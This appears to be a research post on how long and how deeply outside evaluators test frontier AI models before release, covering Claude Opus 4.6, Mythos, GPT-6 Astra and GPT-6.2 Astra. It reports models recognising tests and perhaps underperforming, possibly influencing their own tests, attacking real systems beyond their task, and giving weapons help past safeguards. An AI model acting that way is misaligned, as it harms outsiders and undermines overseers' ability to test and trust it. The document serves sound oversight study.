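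Apollo had also received an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and that time its findings led it to advise against deployment. An "early" snapshot comes from an early point in training, but a developer can still hand it over late, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6.

### What Anthropic's staff did with more time

Anthropic's staff tested snapshots of Opus 4.6 throughout training, as they had for Opus 4. Anthropic does not date these tests, so it is unknown how long a head start the staff had. But Anthropic's biology tests show where a head start was useful.

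As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, staff used an earlier snapshot for the slow tests that involved people, and relied on automated scores to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model.

In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those using Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In another trial, experts spent three days writing a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Protocols from the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic's warning level was fewer than 1.8.

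Anthropic relied mainly on these trials, and on red teaming by more than a dozen experts, to decide before release whether the model needed ASL-4 protections. Its policy ties ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, to models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic could no longer rule this out with automated biology tests, because Opus 4.6 scored so well on them. It decided that ASL-3 was still sufficient.

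An outside group with one week would have struggled to recruit participants, run a three-day trial and grade the results. This is good evidence that early access matters for misuse testing, but weaker evidence for hiring in-house experts, because Deloitte designed the virology trial and its scoring. Outsiders could run such trials if they received the earlier snapshot at the same time as staff.

Staff could also work on the problem that stopped Apollo. They suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and reran some alignment tests. Anthropic concluded that the model's awareness of testing might modestly reduce its bad behaviour, especially its cooperation with misuse. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators have not yet tried this depth of access on closed models. Extra days with ordinary access would have let Apollo develop other experiments, but not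 use this method.

Anthropic did not fix every problem its staff found through early access. In a small staff pilot where Opus 4.6 operated a simulated computer desktop, an automated tester got it to write detailed instructions in a spreadsheet for producing mustard gas. Opus 4.5 had the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that its usual training was probably less effective in this setting and released the model. By contrast, it responded to the model's growing cybersecurity abilities by adding safeguards around it, including faster detection of misuse.

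### Staff ran short of time too

Anthropic's staff did not run three of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public cybersecurity test, because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". They also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic saw no significant danger this time, but warned that rushed teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand, and that a misaligned model could exploit this to influence its own tests.

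Participants in the virology trial had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 group made more critical errors than the Opus 4.5 group, but it had one day less to work, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Anthropic does not say why it changed the trial's length.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic now releases models every month or two and gives outside testers only days, which "is not enough time". The release dates roughly support the claim about pace. Opus 4.5 came out 56 days after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later. The commentary's author would probably have supported releasing Opus 4.6 after proper testing, so the complaint is about how Anthropic decided to release it.

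Frequent releases do help outside testers in one way, because a finding that comes too late for one model can still affect the next. An earlier UK AISI audit found that Claude too often refused to help with safety research. Anthropic then built a narrower test for such refusals, and Opus 4.6 did better on it. UK AISI was also able to check for itself, and its follow-up found a similar improvement. Anthropic does not say that the audit caused the improvement.

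### Testing windows since 2024

The table below compares Opus 4.6 with other releases. Most of the figures come from system cards and METR's reports, as quoted by miclchen. Many developers publish no testing times, so these releases may not be typical. Some sources give how long outside testers had access, while others give how long they spent working, so the last column gives the most weekdays each period could contain.

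| Release | Outside tester | Published time | Subject | Weekdays, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days of access | Autonomy | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | Autonomy | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | Autonomy | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Autonomy | 11 or 15 |
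| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with a first checkpoint four weeks before release | Autonomy | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release | Alignment | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks of work | Autonomy | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days of testing | Alignment | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days of testing | Alignment | 3 |
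| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | Misuse (biology) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | Misuse (cybersecurity) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | First checkpoint 12 days before release | Alignment | 8 |

Only two of the twelve rows concern misuse. METR's rows dominate the table, and its *Evaluation reports* describes its work as testing autonomous capabilities, such as carrying out long software tasks without help. Its GPT-5 tests covered automated AI research, a model copying itself and escaping control, and sabotage, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. They did not cover help with weapons. METR's short testing windows are a reason to worry about outside testing in general, but only indirect evidence about a biologist's access.

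The other published time windows for misuse testing are also short. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5, and CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red teaming.

The kind of access METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol, released later in 2026, is clearer than how long it lasted. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a technical setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account.

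METR's experience suggests that more time helps. In six days with o1-preview, METR found no abilities beyond those of the best public model it had tested. But it could not confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do, because small improvements to the software around the model had raised its scores substantially and many of its remaining failures looked fixable.

With GPT-5, METR had more than three times as long. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. She also credited better evaluation science, and OpenAI had given METR the model's full reasoning and background information, so the improvement was not due to time alone.

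### Late handovers and fixed launch dates

OpenAI gave METR 6 days with o1-preview, at least 15 with o3 and up to 28 with GPT-5. The next listed window, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was about two weeks. METR was an outside organisation throughout this period, so being outside the company cannot explain these differences.

Contracts are also an unlikely explanation. METR worked with OpenAI on one model after another, so the two organisations already knew each other's terms. They also had no fee to negotiate, because METR accepts no payment for these assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies provide only access and free use of the models. No account of these windows attributes a late start to paperwork.

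Comparing when staff and outside testers got the same version helps show whether the outsiders had less time because they were outsiders. If engineers finish the launch candidate a week before a fixed launch date, staff also have only a week to test it. But if staff have had a snapshot for a month and the developer gives it to outsiders in the final week, the outsiders have three fewer weeks because the developer chose to wait.

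UK AISI's snapshot of Opus 4.6 and Apollo's first checkpoint were both early versions. The GPT-4.5 checkpoint that METR received a week before the release was also an earlier version. The developers had these versions before the finished models, so they could presumably have shared them sooner. They may have needed some time to prepare, since outside testers need a secure connection and someone to answer questions. But the testers probably lost most of the time because they were outside the company.

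The missing Cybench tests, however, were a scheduling problem, because staff already had the model but did not have time to run everything. Either explanation could apply to CAISI's testing windows, since Anthropic does not say which version CAISI used or when staff first had that version.

Apollo was limited by both late access and a lack of suitable experiments. It received the model less than two weeks before launch and had no experiments ready for a model that so often recognised a test. Apollo might have developed them if Anthropic had supplied the checkpoint a month earlier, though 12 days might have been enough if they had already existed.

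UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". The published testing time for Opus 4.6 was even shorter.

### When the schedule shrinks for everyone

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

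OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini that month. METR had 15 days or three weeks with them, longer than it had with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, so testing time had not fallen for every outsider. But METR's experience doesn't show how long OpenAI's own biologists had. According to its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI judged both models to be below its High threshold in every category it tracked, so mistakes in testing would have mattered most if they had led OpenAI to miss a High capability.

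If the report was right, being on staff protected testers from short testing windows less than the timing argument assumes. In the invented example from the first section, staff had 60 days, enough for three rounds of retraining. If the developer cuts that to 14 days, they cannot finish even one round, because testing and retraining take 17 days. They can still complete two rounds of classifier fixes, compared with one for an outsider who has a week. The in-house advantage falls from three rounds of retraining to one extra round of classifier fixes.

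OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable, since an automated test that once took days may take minutes. But automation cannot speed up a three-day trial with human participants in this way. On a tight schedule, the developer has to run the trial on an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, shorten it, or skip it. Early access becomes more valuable as the schedule shrinks, provided that testing during training continues and only the final stage gets shorter.

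### Twenty business days

Two standards suggest that outside testers should have at least 20 business days in many cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls this "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says it is "often necessary" when evaluators assess "substantially novel systems".

Both allow exceptions. The word "most" in the EU code allows a shorter period for some risks and methods. AEF-1 says 20 days are "often" necessary, and only for substantially new systems.

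It is debatable whether Opus 4.6 was substantially new. In the creative biology trial, the results of people who used it showed no statistically significant difference from those of people who used Opus 4.5. But in cybersecurity, it reached the limit of all Anthropic's existing tests and showed signs of abilities that staff had not expected until later. A developer could reasonably argue for a short biology review, but the case for a short cyber review is much weaker.

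GPT-5 is the only release in the table that could have met the 20-day standard. METR first got access on 10 July, exactly 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August. But METR's work lasted three weeks, or about 15 business days, and it is unclear whether its access continued until launch. CAISI's two testing windows for Opus 4.6 were each a quarter of the recommended length.

The number of days is an imperfect measure of testing, because a large team can do more in a week than one person can in a month. Charnock and colleagues assume a constant number of testers when they compare short and long windows. CAISI did extensive cyber testing in a week, using tens of millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). But some work takes time however many people are available, such as waiting for trial participants to finish or designing a new test after the first one fails.

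### How much access, and for how long

Charnock and colleagues combine time and depth of access in a three-level scale. At the shallowest level, black-box access, testers can only ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see part of the model's workings or train it further, and white-box access gives them full access to its internals.

| Access level | Access to the model | Time | Suggested use |
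|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the model's written reasoning | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each word and the classifiers' responses | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internal activity and to the classifiers | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

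Evaluators also receive more information at the higher levels, from a list of safeguards at AL1 to full internal test reports at AL3. The levels are the authors' interpretation of what is appropriate under the EU code, and the authors expect the levels to change.

Even AL1, which they suggest for minor updates, gives testers 20 business days. None of the published testing windows for Opus 4.6 was that long, however deep the access. AL1 is therefore stricter than AEF-1, which recommends 20 days only for substantially new systems.

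Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. That may be true of dangerous-capability tests, the subject of their paper, but outsiders have had longer for other work. UK AISI spent at least 68 days on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, and GPT-4o's red teaming began about two and a half months before launch. In both cases, outsiders started on earlier models or snapshots instead of waiting for a launch candidate.

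Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers need fewer repeated questions to get a reliable result. Extra information is less useful when the window is very short, because evaluators may not have time to read it. Longer windows require the developer's staff to spend more time supervising the work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes another scale, running from audits with a fixed time limit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Continuous checks would address Apollo's problem better than a fixed number of days before each launch, because Apollo could develop its experiments between releases. They would also give outsiders some of the continuity that employees have.

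Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, half the time between the releases of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A developer releasing models at that pace would find it hard to accept a testing period that starts only once the launch candidate is finished. It could avoid most of the delay by giving outside testers a snapshot during training and then a few days with the launch candidate, which is roughly how Anthropic's staff tested Opus 4.6.

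## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: testing cyber capability before release

In spring 2026, UK AISI tested two checkpoints of one Anthropic model on the same simulated cyberattack, and the newer checkpoint did better. That August, OpenAI warned that a model it was still developing might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards at that threshold even during development.

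### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally. It considered the model's hacking abilities so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and there was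 no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended systems.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The older checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower.

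UK AISI does not give the dates on which it received the checkpoints, but it calls the April work pre-deployment testing, so it presumably had the older checkpoint before the announcement on 7 April. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discussed the results on 14 April, so they were public by then. UK AISI received the newer checkpoint later and published those results on 13 May, as *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported two days afterwards. It had the newer checkpoint for at most 36 days before publishing.

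Six successes look twice as good as three, but ten attempts each are too few to rule out luck. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts overall. If the checkpoints were equally capable, the probability that exactly k of those 9 would belong to the older one is

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) ÷ C(20, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 gives about 0.37. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and it means that chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower results point the same way but don't settle the matter. UK AISI does not say how many attempts the older checkpoint had, but even if it failed ten out of ten, the same test gives about 0.21.

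UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can "meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities". That is plausible, but the computing budget also affects these estimates, since Mythos Preview was still improving when its attempts reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

If the improvement was real, an employee who tested an earlier checkpoint might have underestimated the model even more. UK AISI could update its estimate because Anthropic gave it a later version.

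### OpenAI's August warning

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help
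- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI based the warning on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on "expert assessments". It did not name the tests or the version of Astra, or say who employed the experts. It said government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model later, so the warning seems to have come mainly from its own staff.

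OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the threshold. It gave further details two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test of Astra | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 known flaws in a browser component | OpenAI | Full score, possibly inflated because Astra had seen some flaws in training |
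| Exploiting 20 newer flaws in the same component | OpenAI | Much higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model |
| Attacking a well-protected browser | OpenAI's security experts | Working attack on the official release after 41 hours |
| Attacking a well-protected operating system | OpenAI's security experts | Working attack within 12 hours |
| 226 challenges involving real software and hardware | Irregular, an outside security company | 86 solved, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

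OpenAI does not say which of these tests came before the August warning. The test on newer flaws probably came after it, because that set includes some flaws disclosed as late as August.

The browser test shows how security specialists can make an evaluation more reliable. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then determined that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so OpenAI had Astra adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Without the experts' check, OpenAI might have relied on a success against a weaker target.

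Irregular's results suggest that Astra was a large advance, but they are weaker evidence that it was Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system. But Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The clearest published evidence about well-protected systems came from OpenAI's own experts.

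This is the strongest case so far for having security experts on staff, though an outside team with the same version of the model, computing power and time might have done as well. OpenAI's published expert tests cover only one browser and one operating system, while one way to reach the threshold requires attacks on "many" systems, so the designation still took some judgement.

Even this warning came late by OpenAI's own policy. Staff were already using Astra, and some of that work did not meet the security requirements that OpenAI introduced in response. Testing an earlier checkpoint might have given the company time to put those protections in place first.

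### What changed in 27 days

OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. It encrypted the model's checkpoints, restricted access to networks and tools, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing required for the work it covered.

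OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. In its September account, OpenAI says the pause followed an earlier security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so it was not simply a response to the warning about Astra. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August.

Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, although half of them came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came after 7 August, and its staff may have started the relevant training before they knew that Astra might be Critical.

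The search for jailbreaks led more directly to a fix. OpenAI's automated testing found new ways to get help developing attacks, and the company added protections against them. Four private organisations also tried to break the safeguards but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

OpenAI's internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the company's safeguard policies. The outside testers could see which parts of the safeguards had blocked them, but had less information overall. OpenAI also had a lot of computing power. One part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. These advantages could explain the different results even if both groups started on the same day.

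The most visible change was in who could use Astra's cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the restrictions on 1 September, and OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. According to the announcement quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

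At first, only a small group of testers had access for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak Blue, a programme that relaxes some safeguards for approved users. When OpenAI tested requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of them with the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI could have imposed these limits even if the finding had come in the final week before release, so early testing is more clearly linked to safer development of Astra than to a safer product.

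### What UK AISI found in Astra

UK AISI also tested Astra before its release. OpenAI does not say when the institute received the model or which checkpoint it had. If UK AISI began only after the August statement, it had less than four weeks to test the model.

The main UK AISI findings in the system card concern misalignment. UK AISI placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests, where internet access seemed to be available by accident, and checked whether the model would attack targets outside the task. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it had no access to real systems. Astra acted maliciously in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly.

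OpenAI's staff had also tested for similar behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on systems outside its task in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that a zero in one test does not prove a model will respect limits elsewhere. UK AISI's result supports that warning, because an outside team using a different test found a problem that OpenAI's staff had not seen in their own.

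The problem may be less serious than it looks. Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. UK AISI was still studying whether this affected the model's behaviour.

OpenAI published a summary of these findings on the day of release. UK AISI published its own account 25 days later, on 28 September, and reported that Astra behaved this way more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI does not link the finding to any change in Astra before release, but it did fix a problem that an outside biology team found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

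Apollo Research had only three days to test a near-final version of Astra. It saw little deception, but the model often wrote that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of deception substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It had reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testers often turn off some of a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack. In July 2026, tests run by UK AISI, Irregular and OpenAI all ended with models acting on real systems.

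| Who ran the test | Internet access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Deliberately switched on | 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, some aimed at real people and organisations |
| Irregular | Left on by mistake | A model broke into a real website |
| OpenAI | Models got past the intended limits | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |

UK AISI ran its tests from 25 to 28 July. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker, but it did not clearly tell them how they could use that access. AISI considers the unclear instructions a possible cause of the incident. Its *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as "deliberately permissive". Its technical paper, as quoted by Willison, says the attempts against outsiders failed and caused no known harm.

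UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July. Two of the 19 actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). A developer can therefore go days without knowing what its model has done in outside testing.

Irregular made a more basic mistake. It told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in the test setup gave them access. A target's made-up name matched a real web address, and a model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and added safeguards. It also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment.

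Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and later resumed them. UK AISI's tests began two days after the halt and included Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the halt evidently did not stop every outside test of an Anthropic model. Still, it exposed a weakness of relying on outside testers, who can lose all their testing time to a security problem however good their contract is.

Testing by OpenAI's staff was no safer. Their agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, though Astra was not among the models involved. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. After the incident, OpenAI halted some of its research and reviewed each project before letting it resume, so employees also lost testing time.

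Safe testing now requires security preparation as well as contracts. OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to its outside partners for the riskiest tests and to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards. On 1 October, UK AISI described recent security changes to its own testing and said it had more work to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, although the Hugging Face incident also began inside a company.

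## GPT-6.2 Astra: an outside biology team's finding, fixed before release

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to SecureBio, the outside biosecurity group that had already tested ChatGPT agent, gpt-oss and GPT-5.5. SecureBio found that without its classifiers, the model almost never refused one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that always refused such requests, and released the model on 17 November. Few of the earlier cases include a misuse finding, a fix and dates for both.

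### Three weeks of testing

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the timeline:

| Date | Event | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives the model | 0 |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated launch-candidate configurations | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
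| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 22 |

SecureBio got the model on a Monday and reported its first findings that Friday. It had 15 weekdays between first access and its final report, fewer than the 20 business days often necessary under AEF-1 for substantially new systems.

The versions SecureBio tested all came from the same checkpoint but had different safeguards. One had OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, so testers could see what the model itself would refuse. Another was a helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree". Three more had the full safeguards of the finished product. SecureBio could compare the versions to tell whether the model or a classifier had stopped a request.

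The assessment had four parts:

- **Knowledge tests** of difficult questions from biology research and laboratory work.
- **Agentic tests**, in which the model plans and carries out long tasks with software tools.
- **A refusal test called BioTIER**, which checks whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and still answers harmless ones.
- **Manual probing** by SecureBio's virologists, who explored what the model knew and how willing it was to answer high-risk questions.

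### Very capable, but little changed

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did equally well on a newer edition that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts, and both scores were about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's. The new model also improved modestly on questions about dangerous human pathogens, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of very specialised knowledge. These scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure its knowledge rather than how much of it the public can get.

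In one agentic test, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them. The helpful-only version reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the original tools' performance, depending on the task. Another test measures whether an agent can get around the screening of DNA orders. On that test it scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only version. SecureBio concluded that the model showed no distinct step change in biological ability.

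Differences of two or three points between models may mean little. On 30 October, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The model had web search when it got the original score, but the models it was compared with did not. The correction was almost as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's gain in virology.

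*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card, notes that another outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology. The commentary suggests that the model may have recognised some tests and held back. OpenAI did see more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, but that is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance. The two groups also used different tests, which could explain why their results disagree.

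### From 2.1% to 100%

Companies that make custom DNA screen orders to avoid unknowingly supplying part of a dangerous pathogen. In its screening-evasion test, SecureBio asks a model to help get around these checks, and a well-protected model should refuse.

With its classifiers off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. Earlier OpenAI checkpoints had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off.

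The model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help with evasion. SecureBio's testers recognised that a user could still apply the same help to a harmful sequence. A simple count might have classed these responses as safe, since the model never worked on the dangerous material. Recognising the risk took a biologist's judgement, while the low refusal rate would have been obvious to an engineer running the test.

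In April, SecureBio had seen a related problem in GPT-5.5. When the model refused an older screening-evasion task, it typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On other tasks, it declined the request, proposed a safer alternative and then gave advice that also met the original goal. A 100% refusal rate is therefore fully reassuring only if the refusals contain no useful help.

### What the repair added

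The versions with full safeguards blocked every screening-evasion request throughout the assessment. The repair made no difference to these requests in the ordinary product, because its classifiers would have blocked them even if OpenAI had released the first version.

The fix mattered for anyone who got past the classifiers. In an invented example, an attacker finds a disguise that gets 10 out of 1,000 dangerous requests past them. At the first version's refusal rate, the model would probably have helped with all 10. At the updated version's rate, it would have refused all 10, provided the disguise did not also weaken the model's own refusals.

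SecureBio points out that a developer could switch off a model's usual classifiers for trusted customers, so attackers are not the only people who might use the model without them. OpenAI had already begun to relax its limits for some laboratories. On 30 October, it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that refuses fewer dual-use questions and is available only to organisations OpenAI approves. Infobae does not report that OpenAI switched off the classifiers for these customers, but the more a company varies the protections outside the model, the more it relies on the model itself to refuse the worst requests.

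A repair can also make a model refuse too much. A model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score on the screening-evasion test but be useless to biologists. BioTIER checks for this, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models that refuse dangerous questions most often also tend to refuse more of the permitted ones, usually those closest to the dangerous material.

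### Did the repair need a new checkpoint?

OpenAI supplied the updated version within seven days of the preliminary report. That speed suggests a simpler fix than the one for Claude Opus 4, whose resistance to harmful instructions took multiple rounds of training changes to restore.

SecureBio says the versions it tested shared one checkpoint, and OpenAI can change what a model refuses without replacing the checkpoint. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to have an adjustable refusal boundary, so that the model could become more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. GPT-Rosalind-6 uses the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but has different limits on what it answers. According to Infobae, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of one set of questions about biological risk, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%.

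In its system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". This may be the repair that SecureBio saw, but SecureBio found that the model was failing to refuse even without a jailbreak. The two problems could have the same cause, or OpenAI could have fixed them separately.

OpenAI may have trained the updated version a little further, even though SecureBio counts it as a variant of the same checkpoint. SecureBio also counts the helpful-only version as a variant of that checkpoint, and developers often make such versions with extra training. SecureBio reports that the repair worked but doesn't say how OpenAI made it.

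How far this result applies elsewhere depends on how OpenAI fixed the problem. If OpenAI only changed a setting, the case resembles the quick classifier repairs of 2025 and is little evidence of whether an outsider's finding could lead to a slow repair in time. If OpenAI retrained the model, an outside team prompted a change to a model-level safeguard within a week, faster than the 14 days assumed for retraining in the first section's invented example.

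### Whether OpenAI's staff already knew

OpenAI's staff must have had the checkpoint before SecureBio did, since they prepared the versions for testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, says the company evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage of development and requires a safety review before the next stage. Even so, the model OpenAI gave SecureBio had a large gap in its refusals.

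OpenAI's staff may have missed the problem if they tested mainly with the classifiers on, because every screening-evasion request would have failed and the model would have looked safe. They may also have lacked a suitable test. Under its published principles, SecureBio keeps some test questions entirely private and does not give developers the solutions to the others. OpenAI therefore could not necessarily have run SecureBio's test, though an in-house biologist could have written a similar one.

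Or staff may have found the gap but not yet closed it. In that case, SecureBio's report may have made the repair more urgent or just confirmed that it was needed. The fix would then have been quick partly because OpenAI had started work on it earlier, and the case would give the timing argument some support.

Another possibility is that OpenAI set up the first version with looser refusals than it ever intended to release, either by mistake or because the classifiers were supposed to handle these requests. The setting would still be worth correcting, but the finding would not show that staff had overlooked a weakness in the planned product.

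Neither SecureBio nor OpenAI, in the passage thezvi quotes, says which explanation is right. A dated internal test result would show whether staff already knew about the gap. If they had missed it, early access was not enough to find it. If they already knew, the outside team contributed less than the order of events suggests.

### Early enough, and late enough

OpenAI had the updated version ready 11 days after SecureBio first got access. SecureBio checked that version some time between 6 and 13 November, so the process from first access to that check took 11 to 18 days. An outside team can therefore complete this process before release, though it may need more than two weeks.

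Finding the weakness a month earlier would probably have changed little, because OpenAI had a repair 11 days before the launch and had completely fixed the refusals on this test. The extra month would have mattered if the first repair had failed. SecureBio delivered its final report only four days before the release, so a second repair started then would have run past the release date if it took as long as the first.

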